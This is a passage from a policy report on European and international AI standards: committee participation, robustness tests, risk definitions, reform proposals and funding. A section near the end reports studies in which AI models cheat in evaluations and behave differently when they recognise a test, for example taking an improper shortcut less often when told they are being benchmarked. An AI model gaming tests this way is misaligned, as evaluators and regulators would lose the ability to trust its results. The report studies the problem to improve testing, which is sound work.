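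ETUC does not report which countries objected or what they wanted. Some may have thought the draft too strict and others too weak. Still, the result shows that consensus among a working group's experts does not guarantee agreement among national bodies, and that a group with allies in several national committees can gain more than a group with a single seat in Brussels.

Wider participation could make a standard less precise. Gornet argues that standards bodies "play it safe" on values such as fairness by writing general requirements, and that JTC 21's trustworthiness framework risks repeating what ethics charters and the Act already say. If a company and a trade union cannot agree on an acceptable error rate, both may accept a requirement that providers choose an appropriate one. Industry pressure can lead to the same wording, so a reader cannot tell from vague wording alone who won the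 argument. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders preferred standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements.

### Regulators

National authorities have good reason to help write the standards because they will have to enforce the AI Act. An inspector who has tried to reconstruct a rejected loan application knows which entries a log must contain. The Commission has urged national authorities several times to take part, through the committee that deals with standards and through a subgroup of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act. The repeated requests suggest that many stayed away, but there is no public count. The survey result that the Commission cited counts public authorities together with academics, civil society and independents.

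Nolefa, a project with a direct connection to enforcement, has liaison status with JTC 21 and reported to its meeting in May 2025. The project is a pilot for a future EU facility that would test AI systems for market authorities. Its staff can check whether an outside laboratory could repeat a test described in a draft standard.

Commission officials have the clearest record of changing texts. JTC 21 gave up on using ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act and rewrote its cybersecurity draft after they criticized both documents. Their influence comes from the Commission's power to decide whether to cite a standard, so an additional seat for a consumer group or union would not give it comparable influence.

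### China, the United States and SC 42

SC 42, the international subcommittee, makes some of the decisions that shape European standards. Of the 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by May 2025, eight were adopted from ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found seven international drafts with a named editor on JTC 21's work programme. Six of the editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM.

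Nationality is a poor guide to whose interests these people serve. In January 2025 a vice-president of the Chinese company Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, but the American standards body ANSI runs the subcommittee's secretariat, which nominates the chair under ISO and IEC rules. The convenors of SC 42's working groups included employees of Huawei, Japan's Fujitsu and America's Nvidia, as well as a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft.

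These posts show that both Chinese and American companies invest in SC 42, but not how much either government spends or whether it directs the experts. No national account of standards work includes companies' salaries and travel budgets. There is even less evidence on AI work at ITU, where the 194 member states can speak for themselves, whereas in ISO a government needs to work through a company or a private standards body.

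The Commission left ETSI out of its AI request, and CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023) reports that observers saw this as an attempt to limit foreign influence, because ETSI is more open to individual foreign companies. The decision had a limited effect, since American and Chinese companies with European branches could still join JTC 21 through the national bodies. One JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about meetings where nobody else in the room was European.

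Public-interest groups find it harder to take part in SC 42 than in JTC 21. The Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join SC 42, and Dornier said that following both committees would require twice the resources. ETUC acknowledged that none of the contributors to the inclusiveness newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney in person. They relied instead on meeting documents, which are a better record of decisions than of arguments.

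### Countries without delegates

Even within Europe, attendance is uneven. People from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting, although CEN and CENELEC have members in 34. When JTC 21 asked national bodies whether Europe should adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary standard, without legal effect under the Act, 21 approved and five abstained. The other eight have no recorded position. Some may have had no interest in the question, but a small national body may also have nobody able to assess it.

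Poorer countries that want a voice in SC 42, which met in Delhi and Sydney in 2025, face longer journeys. The committee has at least six working groups, so sending one expert to each would cost about €137,000 a year at the middle-case cost used earlier. Lower salaries would reduce that figure in many countries, but air fares would be no lower. Each country has one vote in SC 42, whatever its size. A country with no delegate in the working groups can use that vote to accept or reject a text, but has little chance to shape it.

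A shortage of specialists also limits participation. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how AI researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America leave for richer countries, which offer higher salaries and better equipment. A national committee in Lagos may therefore lose someone who could have reviewed a draft standard. Okolo and Raji argue that countries in these regions should help originate international agreements, not just attend on the sidelines or sign a finished text. The same argument applies to ISO and IEC standards because trade rules give them weight.

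The international bodies accept that they have a problem with participation. At a summit in Seoul in December 2025, IEC, ISO and ITU committed to a more inclusive community and to more work with companies on building AI skills, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). Within SC 42, Canada proposed making it easier to join, and the subcommittee surveyed its national members in 2025 on how they recruit and keep experts. Better onboarding would help new delegates who are confused by the procedures, but it would not pay for their flights or the months of reading between meetings.

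## Whether AI safety is understood well enough to standardise

More money and wider participation help a committee most when somebody already knows what a good standard would contain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the unsolved problems in managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose models by cause. Some exist because researchers have not agreed on the science, some because AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management, and others because companies have not applied methods that experts already accept. A well-funded committee could write down the accepted methods and negotiate over the conflicting practices, but it would have to wait for researchers to settle the science.

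### What a checkable requirement contains

A safety requirement that an outsider can check has four parts: a defined property, a metric, a test procedure and a threshold. For a kettle, the property might be how hot the handle gets, and the metric its temperature in degrees Celsius. The procedure might be to boil a litre of water in a room at 20°C and measure the handle a minute later, and the threshold might be 55°C. Two laboratories that follow this procedure should agree on whether the kettle passes.

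The European Commission and CEN-CENELEC have agreed on a checklist with much the same requirements. As the Commission told the Ombudsman, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A standard should also avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably, which is hard for AI. Where the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, a committee adds nothing by repeating the word, but if it sets a number, it has arguably interpreted the law.

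### Turning "appropriate" robustness into a test

Tamponi and colleagues suggest first asking which aspect of performance has to stay stable and what changes it has to withstand. They compare two studies of software that detects disease in medical images. One team, working on kidney cancer, altered its images with six methods of attack, each at three strengths. The other trained its system to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both systems used the same general type of neural network, but neither test would reveal much about the weakness the other team was looking for.

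A standard would have to settle how much worse an AI system may perform in a new setting. In an invented example, a company sells a system that flags chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The system flags 92% of patients with the disease at the hospital that supplied its training images, but only 84% at a new hospital with different scanners. It would fail a standard that allows a drop of at most five percentage points, because its performance fell by eight.

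A different metric could reverse the conclusion. Both studies used AUROC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If the new scanner lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But the system flags only patients who score above a fixed cut-off, so it would miss more sick patients and still pass a standard that relied on AUROC alone.

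The number of patients matters too. With 200 sick patients from each hospital, the margin of error on the eight-point drop is about six points either way, so the true drop could be as small as two points. With 2,000 from each, the margin shrinks to two points and the failure is clear. A hospital that finds tuberculosis in 1% of the people it screens would have to screen 200,000 people to supply 2,000 cases. Specialist clinics could supply them faster, but their patients may be sicker, which would make the disease easier to detect than in the people the system will be used to screen. Money would help pay for collecting the images and confirming each diagnosis.

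Statistics cannot show that the limit should be five points. If a hospital screens 10,000 people and 100 have tuberculosis, the system misses 8 of them at its original performance and 16 at its performance in the new hospital. A five-point limit would allow it to miss up to 13. The company could lower the cut-off until the system again finds 92 of the 100. If this raised false alarms from 5% to 12% of the 9,900 healthy people, the hospital would call back 693 more healthy people to find 8 more patients. That is about 87 healthy people for each extra patient, and an engineer cannot calculate whether it is worthwhile.

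Averages raise a similar problem. If two thirds of the patients are men, the 84% could be an average of 88% for men and 76% for women.

| Choice | Technical question | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to test | Which changes occur in hospitals, and how do they affect the images? | Should the test cover rare changes that could do great harm? |
| Metric | Which failures does each metric miss? | How much worse is a missed patient than a false alarm? |
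| Number of patients | How large is the margin of error? | Who gets the benefit of the doubt when a result is close? |
| Groups of patients | Does performance differ between groups? | Can a good average make up for a poor result in one group? |
| Threshold | What can the best current systems achieve? | How many missed patients are acceptable? |

### The review of February 2025

Commission officials used the checklist in their February 2025 review and found problems with the drafts' level of detail, scope and fit with one another. The X-ray system shows how such problems can arise. A draft that told the company to choose suitable metrics would be too vague to check. A draft that set a five-point limit for every AI system would be too rigid, because a tool that ranks job applicants may have no agreed correct ranking to compare with. A change of scanner also falls under several standards, including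 those on risk management, datasets and robustness. If their drafters do not coordinate, the company could receive three different instructions.

JTC 21 has had particular trouble deciding where to cover robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to help write a single "trustworthiness framework", describes an earlier plan for that framework to cover five of the ten requested subjects, from logging to robustness. Robustness now has its own part of the framework, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry lists 4 August 2026 as that project's start date, more than three years after the Commission's original request.

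The committee's instructions were partly to blame. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of general requirements that were also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, a combination they consider hardly feasible. The Commission's formal request was more flexible. It allowed specifications for particular sectors and asked for at least a range of technical options where a standard could not cover every use.

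### Two meanings of risk

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit Article 17 because the standard and the AI Act define "risk" differently. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as dangers. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The AI Act's definition is close to Guide 51's, while ISO/IEC 42001 follows the broader definition in ISO 31000.

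Suppose a company finds that its hiring tool wrongly rejects some older applicants. Under the broad definition, the company could treat this mainly as a risk of being sued and weigh it against the sales it would lose by delaying the tool. It could also buy insurance, because ISO 31000 lets a company treat a risk by transferring or accepting it. Insurance would protect the company's finances but leave the applicants no better off. A safety standard would require the company to make the wrongful rejections less likely or less harmful.

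The two systems also have different purposes. In a July 2026 webinar comparing Article 17 with existing standards, BSI (2026) showed that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 provides the strategy for regulatory compliance that the article requires. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, "quality" in the draft of EN 18286 means compliance with the Act. The finished standard also covers consultation on fundamental rights and estimates of the impact on affected people, as BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes.

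Companies that want a general management system can still use ISO/IEC 42001. Europe adopted it as an ordinary standard in March 2026, according to a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2026).

### Why process standards are easier to agree

EN 18286 could resolve these differences without settling how many missed patients are acceptable. An auditor can check that a company has a procedure for setting limits, has followed it and has recorded its reasons. One maker of X-ray software could probably allow a drop of three points and another a drop of fifteen, and both would meet the standard. Firms can agree on such a standard more easily because each keeps its own limits.

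JTC 21's progress fits this explanation. The draft on risk management, which like EN 18286 concerns how companies work, went to public enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The separate robustness project began only in August. The comparison is imperfect because the projects also had different authors and different earlier standards to build on.

A process standard can still protect people. If the company has to record its fifteen-point limit and the reasons for it, a market authority can challenge them. But the authority needs the expertise to do so, and without an agreed test it may struggle to prove that the limit is too lenient. The Commission's preference for product requirements therefore makes sense. EN 18286 is unusual because Article 17 itself regulates how the provider is organised.

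### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems, not on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice covers those models instead. Asianet Newsable reported that thirteen independent experts developed the code, and they worked through four groups, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They finished it in months instead of years, partly because the code, unlike a CEN standard, did not need the approval of national standards bodies.

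The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the code as a practical tool similar to a harmonised standard, but without the presumption of conformity.

Much of the safety chapter concerns how a company is organised. Commitment 8, for example, requires developers to decide who owns, oversees, monitors and independently checks each risk, to give those people enough resources, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of this commitment published by the European Commission in October 2026, includes a detailed checklist. Even a requirement about job responsibilities was therefore unclear enough to need long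 guidance. An auditor can check whether a developer has appointed these people, but the appointments do not limit what the model may do.

In November 2025, the news service MLex reported that the Commission wanted to test the code in practice before turning it into standards (Bertuzzi, 2025). The delay could leave developers without legal certainty until at least 2030. By then, changes in technology or law might have made the planned standards less relevant.

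### Guidance on evaluating models

SC 42's work on testing still suits conventional AI systems best. In December 2025 it circulated a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025). Such methods are easier to apply to an X-ray classifier, which gives one answer per image, than to an agent that can complete a task in hundreds of ways. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, date from before general-purpose models became prominent.

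The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has published a technical report on classifying risks and setting thresholds (cited in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Thresholds in companies' own policies have often been too vague for an outsider to check. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 OpenAI policy that referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical or biological weapons. Two reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a model had reached that level.

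Public institutes have done more work on test procedures, including CAISI's benchmark guidelines and the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In May 2026 AISI also agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on best practice. Shared software helps two laboratories run the same test in the same way, but someone still has to decide what score is safe enough, and neither CAISI nor AISI has the power to set that limit for European law.

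AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a public report on AI trends that brings together two years of government testing. AISI's researchers have since had to examine how models earn their scores, because models sometimes cheat in evaluations. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum, since its monitoring may miss some. A standard test would also need to check how models earn their scores, or it could reward a model for exploiting a fault in the test.

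### Models that recognise a test

Laboratory tests of a product are useful only if it behaves in much the same way outside the laboratory, and that is becoming harder to assume for AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. This figure does not show that the model concluded it was being evaluated, or that it behaved differently as a result. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness that they might be under evaluation to nearly the American level within a few months.

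One small experiment suggests that a model's test result can depend on whether it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. If a standard allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs, adding that sentence would turn a fail into a pass. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version of the model.

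A larger study at OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured changed its score, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions.

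A standard test could pass an unsafe model or fail a safe one, and two laboratories could get the same wrong result. Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. European regulators added tests on the road. An AI standard could require evaluators to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. This would work better for ordinary mistakes than for rare disasters, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, because waiting to observe a disaster in real use would be unacceptable.

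Evaluators could also keep the test cases secret and replace them often, which would stop developers from training a model on them. However, as with classified tests, nobody else could repeat the tests exactly. A standard could reduce this problem by publishing the method for creating cases and letting a public authority hold the cases. A model could still recognise the general style of a test.

### Whether to standardise early

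Some researchers see these problems as a reason to wait. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, whereas European standards take about three years to write. If a cited standard contained an outdated test, companies could keep relying on it until the standards bodies revised the standard or the Commission withdrew the citation.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to turning safety cases into fixed rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. The operator has to argue for the safety of its own design and update the argument as the system changes, which a fixed list of tests does not require. Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI researchers' work on safety cases, much of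 which they say concentrates on showing that tests at release found no serious problem and pays too little attention to safety decisions made during development. Flexible rules can therefore fail too, particularly if the regulator lacks the staff to challenge a weak argument.

Supporters of early standards reply that researchers and companies will put more effort into tests once someone requires them. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum would start the work, and bodies such as ISO or NIST would turn the result into a standard. Companies could test for these skills before a model became dangerous, and outsiders could compare their results. The plan's weakness is that researchers first have to know which skills are necessary, and a model might reach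 the same dangerous ability by another route.

Pistillo also points out that NIST had listed shared testing practices among the subjects "ready for standardization". Academic publishers could create some of the demand without a law. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading machine learning conference set such requirements, which would give researchers who want to publish there a reason to make their tests repeatable.

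Europe's experience gives this view limited support. The Commission formally asked for a robustness standard in 2023, and by December 2026 JTC 21 had not finished one. Three years may be too short a trial, and the request did not in itself pay researchers to invent tests. Demand for standards would probably achieve more if it came with grants for test data and measurement research.

The case for waiting is also much stronger for specific tests and thresholds than for reporting requirements. Standards bodies could already require evaluators to report the model's version, the instructions it received, the number of runs, the margin of error and any sign that the model recognised that it was being tested. These details would remain useful even if researchers replaced every current benchmark. Specific tests and thresholds are more likely to become outdated, so they belong in documents that are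 easier to revise.

Tamponi and colleagues propose such an arrangement, with general standards at the top, more detailed ones for each sector, and an online repository to which companies could suggest new methods. Because new entries would only be informative, the repository could change quickly, but the entries would give no presumption of conformity. A company that replaced a cited test with a better one from the repository could lose that legal protection until the standards bodies revised the standard and the Commission cited it again.

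## What the proposed reforms would fix

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs the European standards system. It would cover every field, and the Commission's main promise is that standards will arrive sooner. A bill in the US Congress would bring private money into NIST's work through a foundation. The two plans address different shortages, and parts of the European plan could conflict with each other.

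### The Commission's proposal

The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). JTC 21 already had deadlines for the AI Act and missed them in April 2025 and August 2026, so clearer deadlines will change little unless missing them has consequences. In July 2025, the environmental group ECOS suggested a stricter version in which standards bodies would stop negotiating extensions, but would check before accepting a request that enough experts had committed time and that money was available for any test campaigns.

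The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use common specifications, its "targeted fallback". A separate package, Omnibus IV, would add common specifications to other product laws, including those on machinery and batteries. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek group that promotes open technologies, points out that the two proposals contain different procedures. Article 41 of the AI Act contains a third. The Commission might therefore face three procedures for AI built into industrial machines unless legislators align them.

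Companies could also use interim documents to support a claim of conformity while a committee finishes the full standard. For AI, this could help more than a shorter vote, because a committee could release the parts it has settled, such as a log format, and keep working on the disputed ones. But legislators would have to decide how much agreement an interim document needs. If a working group could issue one alone, national bodies would lose their chance to object. EN 18286, for example, failed its public enquiry even though its working group supported it unanimously.

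The reforms would let the Commission make more use of outside technical specifications and, for urgent or highly specialised work, turn to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ considers this perhaps the most important change, because many major software standards come from organisations that the EU does not officially recognise. For AI agents, the Commission could ask the IETF for a logging format, so JTC 21 would not have to start from nothing. The change would bring in knowledge that European committees lack, but it could also bring in bodies with less balanced membership, such as the Agentic AI Foundation, where consumer groups that join free of charge have no vote.

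European and national bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part. According to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, the European bodies and any newly designated ones would also have to publish a list of the stakeholders who help develop each standard. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for something similar in its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who encouraged more transparency in November 2026 but did not require a list. A list would reveal little about consultants unless it also named their clients.

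The proposed reforms would create online repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law free of charge. The Brussels Times reports that a new Expert Centre on European Standardisation would provide "strategic steering" and coordinate work across policy areas. The idea dates from the Commission's 2022 standardisation strategy, which also introduced the role of chief standardisation officer. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ likes the idea but wants more detail on appointments and on how the centre would operate. Steering alone would not add people who can draft or test standards, but if the Commission also employed technical specialists at the centre, they could check drafts earlier and write a common specification when a committee failed.

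The Commission mentioned no budget when it announced these measures, but it predicted savings for business, which Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese*, puts at €300 million a year. That is 24 times the roughly €12.5 million a year that the EU now pays in grants to CEN, CENELEC and the four Annex III organisations. Even if the Commission has overestimated the savings several times over, they would justify spending more on the people who write standards.

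The reform will probably come too late for most of the current AI standards. Legislators took eight months to adopt the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, even though they were in a hurry. At the same speed, the new law would enter into force in June 2027, six months before those duties begin.

### Whether six years can become four

The Commission did not explain in its announcement how it calculated that the average time would fall from six years to four, though it had finished an impact assessment at the end of May, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*.

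Members of the European Parliament complained in March 2026 that a standard takes eight years on average. In response, CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) gave the Commission's figure of 6.1 years from request to citation. CEN-CENELEC's policy brief *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* (2026) divides the process into stages. As a rough test of the reforms, the table combines the brief's figures with the largest time savings that seem plausible.

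| Stage | Average in 2024 | How it could get shorter | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission prepares and adopts the request | 1.7 years | The Commission works twice as fast | 0.85 years |
| CEN and CENELEC draft the standard | 3.1 years | Harmonised standards take no longer than ordinary ones, and drafts skip the formal vote | 2.45 years |
| CEN and CENELEC offer the standard and the Commission cites it | 1.2 years | Both keep up the improvements they had made by 2026 | 0.7 years |
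| Total | 6.0 years | | 4.0 years |

Four years is therefore possible, but only if nearly everything goes well. The most certain saving is in the last stage. CEN and CENELEC now offer each finished standard as soon as they publish it, rather than in quarterly batches, and the Commission has cut its citation time from 0.9 to 0.7 years.

The reforms are much less certain to shorten drafting. Ordinary European standards take 2.6 years to draft, half a year less than harmonised ones. CEN-CENELEC attributes the difference to the Commission's checks, but harmonised standards may also take longer because they cover harder subjects. Cutting the checks would also be risky because they are useful, as JTC 21's cybersecurity draft showed.

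Harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC work take 4.4 years to draft, compared with 3.1 years for those that Europe writes itself. Ordinary standards take about the same time either way, so the extra time probably comes largely from fitting international texts to EU law. This weakens the argument that using international standards saves time, and makes JTC 21's decision to write its own quality management standard look more reasonable.

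The average time could also fall without any committee working faster. Suppose CEN and CENELEC take 5.35 years with the new citation times and no formal vote. If existing outside specifications made up a third of the total, and the Commission cited each within 1.3 years, the average would be four years. Companies would benefit only where a good specification already exists, and nobody has written one for bias or robustness.

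Even a four-year process would be too slow for a law like the AI Act if it started only after the law was final. Legislators published the Act in July 2024, so the standards would have arrived in July 2028, seven months after the postponed date for high-risk systems. The Commission can start the process before a law is final, as it did in 2023, and legislators could also allow more time between a law's adoption and the start of duties that depend on standards.

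### Responses from those affected

OpenForum Europe welcomed the proposal. Writing for the group, Adach argued that the existing law had adapted too little to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, whose article closely follows hers, wants the Commission to keep common specifications as a last resort so that they do not become a parallel system.

Small firms have a more mixed view. SBS, the craft and small-business association SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation responded two days after the proposal in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). They liked the idea of citing technical specifications, which could give small firms legal certainty sooner, and welcomed the proposal's decision to broadly keep the present framework for including stakeholders. But they feared fragmentation if the Commission relied on newly designated bodies or common specifications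 except as a strict last resort. A joint paper published by SBS in December repeated the call for stronger representation.

Their most specific objection is that the proposal seems to limit publicly supported stakeholder groups to standards the Commission has requested. SBS could still work on the AI Act standards, since the Commission requested all of them. But it might lose support for following SC 42, whose texts often become European standards. By the time such a text was adopted as a requested European standard, its main concepts would already be settled. At the EESC hearing in March, ETUC's adviser had instead called for the same inclusive procedures for harmonised and ordinary standards.

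At the same hearing, the European Disability Forum wanted to go much further. It opposed outsourcing harmonised standards to the existing bodies and wanted an accountable body with balanced representation to write them, naming the US Access Board and Accessibility Standards Canada as good examples. The Commission instead proposed to keep the partnership with private standards bodies and add duties to it.

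In their March brief, before the Commission published the proposal, CEN and CENELEC argued that they control only about half of the total time, and asked for faster requests, earlier dialogue and more realistic instructions. They are also planning a "Standardization Hub" to bring good documents from outside organisations into the European system. The hub has much the same purpose as the Commission's plan for outside specifications, but CEN and CENELEC would still control what enters the system.

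Parliament and the Council must both agree before the proposal becomes law, and they are at an early stage. The European Commission's *The revision of the Standardisation Regulation* (2026) records that the Commission presented its plans to a Council working party in June. According to the summary in the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026), industry ministers debated public procurement, an industrial support law and better regulation on 3 December. The summary does not list the standards proposal. Work on Omnibus IV is further along. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a table from March, sets out the institutions' positions on that package side by side. Legislators could therefore settle the rules on common specifications for machinery before they agree on the general ones.

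### A foundation for NIST

The American bill, the EPIC Act, would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could take money from companies, philanthropies and other partners to support NIST and its units, including CAISI. Members introduced the bill in the 2023–24 Congress and again in the present one. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it a third time.

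IFP favours the foundation because it could run large fellowship programmes and ambitious partnerships with industry, which federal agencies are poorly suited to run alone. A $5 million gift would pay for about 14 technical specialists for one year, based on IFP's estimate of their cost. IFP accepts that CAISI would still need money from Congress for its main work, since donors can stop giving at any time.

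Private money would also create conflicts of interest. The AI developers with the most to give are the companies whose models CAISI tests. If one of them paid for a fellow who helped set the pass mark for a safety test, outsiders would have reason to doubt the result even if the fellow did nothing wrong. The foundation could reduce this risk by pooling donations, publishing donors' names and barring fellows from working on their sponsors' models. It could not prevent the White House from keeping CAISI's findings secret, though it might pay university researchers to publish similar work.

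The administration could act sooner by moving money within NIST. IFP says leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of the $1.1 billion account that funds NIST's laboratories. Raising CAISI's budget from the $27 million requested for 2027 to the $84 million IFP recommends would take about 7% of that flexible money. But CAISI depends on the laboratories that would lose the money. CAISI could also borrow staff from other agencies or charge them for evaluations, though IFP regards these as stopgaps.

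### The options compared

The costs below are rough, and most come from calculations in earlier sections. The range for open access is based on the earlier estimates of lost sales at ISO and IEC and excludes national bodies' losses.

| Option | Shortage it relieves | Rough yearly cost | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger core grants | Money for secretariats | €2.4 million to double the EU's operating grant to CEN and CENELEC | Weak: officials did not blame JTC 21's delay mainly on money | The money may not reach the people who draft |
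| Paid expert fellowships | Expert time | €344,000 for 15 part-time seats, or €1.44 million for 12 full-time editors | Moderate: JTC 21 lacked drafters, and present fellowships cover little of their time | Too few people have the right skills |
| Public technical staff | Technical knowledge | $7 million for 20 specialists; $26–84 million for CAISI | Good for testing, weak for drafting | Political interference |
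| Open access with replacement funding | None directly; it protects existing income | CHF 5–20 million for ISO and IEC | Moderate: ETSI publishes free, but its members have more reason to pay | Governments grant access and later cut the funding |
| Faster procedure | Procedure | Little public money | Good for modest savings: the enquiry and vote normally take 20 weeks | Committees publish known mistakes |
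| Fallback specifications | Procedure, when a committee fails | Up to $7 million if the Commission hires 20 drafters | Untested under the AI Act | Copyright disputes and a parallel system |
| NIST foundation | Money and expert time | No reliable estimate; $5 million would fund about 14 specialists | Indirect: other US health and science agencies have similar foundations | Donors gain influence over tests of their own products |

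Fellowships look cheap partly because their cost estimate covers only one committee. Public technical staff cost more, but their tests and data could help many committees.

### Where the reforms conflict

Faster procedures can make participation easier or harder, depending on which part gets shorter. A twelve-week enquiry gives a volunteer with five hours a week 60 hours to read a draft and comment on it. Halving the enquiry would leave the volunteer 30 hours, while a company with four people each working the same hours would still have 120. Shortening the whole project would help the volunteer. On the middle-case assumptions, cutting the drafting from 3.1 years to two would save about €25,000 per expert. Orgalim also expects shorter projects to attract more experts, as long as quality and consensus do not suffer. The Commission and the standards bodies could therefore cut their own waiting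 time without shortening the comment period.

Sales income helps pay for editors and project managers, so free access to standards conflicts with firmer deadlines unless someone replaces that income. At the EESC hearing, BusinessEurope pointed out that free access costs money. SBS and its partners fear that the EU will find this money by cutting support for small firms' experts. Legislators could prevent this by writing a separate payment for access into the EU's next long-term budget, although a later budget could remove it.

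Copyright also complicates fallback specifications. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that the Commission may have to choose between leaving international standards out of its specifications and copying them without compensation. Leaving them out would take Europe further from global practice, and copying them could lead to another lawsuit like the one ISO and IEC brought in 2024. A licence would solve the problem if ISO and IEC agreed on a price with the Commission.

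Several of the reforms would also need the same people. If the Commission hired an editor of the bias standard for its new centre, JTC 21 would lose a drafter who would be very hard to replace. Part-time secondments would let the editor do both jobs, and research grants could increase the number of specialists over several years.

Companies lend engineers to standards committees partly because they can shape the result, so some would stop if the Commission often replaced a committee's draft with its own. But if it never did, a company that wanted to delay a legal duty would have little to fear from missing a deadline. The Commission would need enough specialists to make the threat of writing its own draft believable, even if they spent most of their time reviewing committees' drafts.
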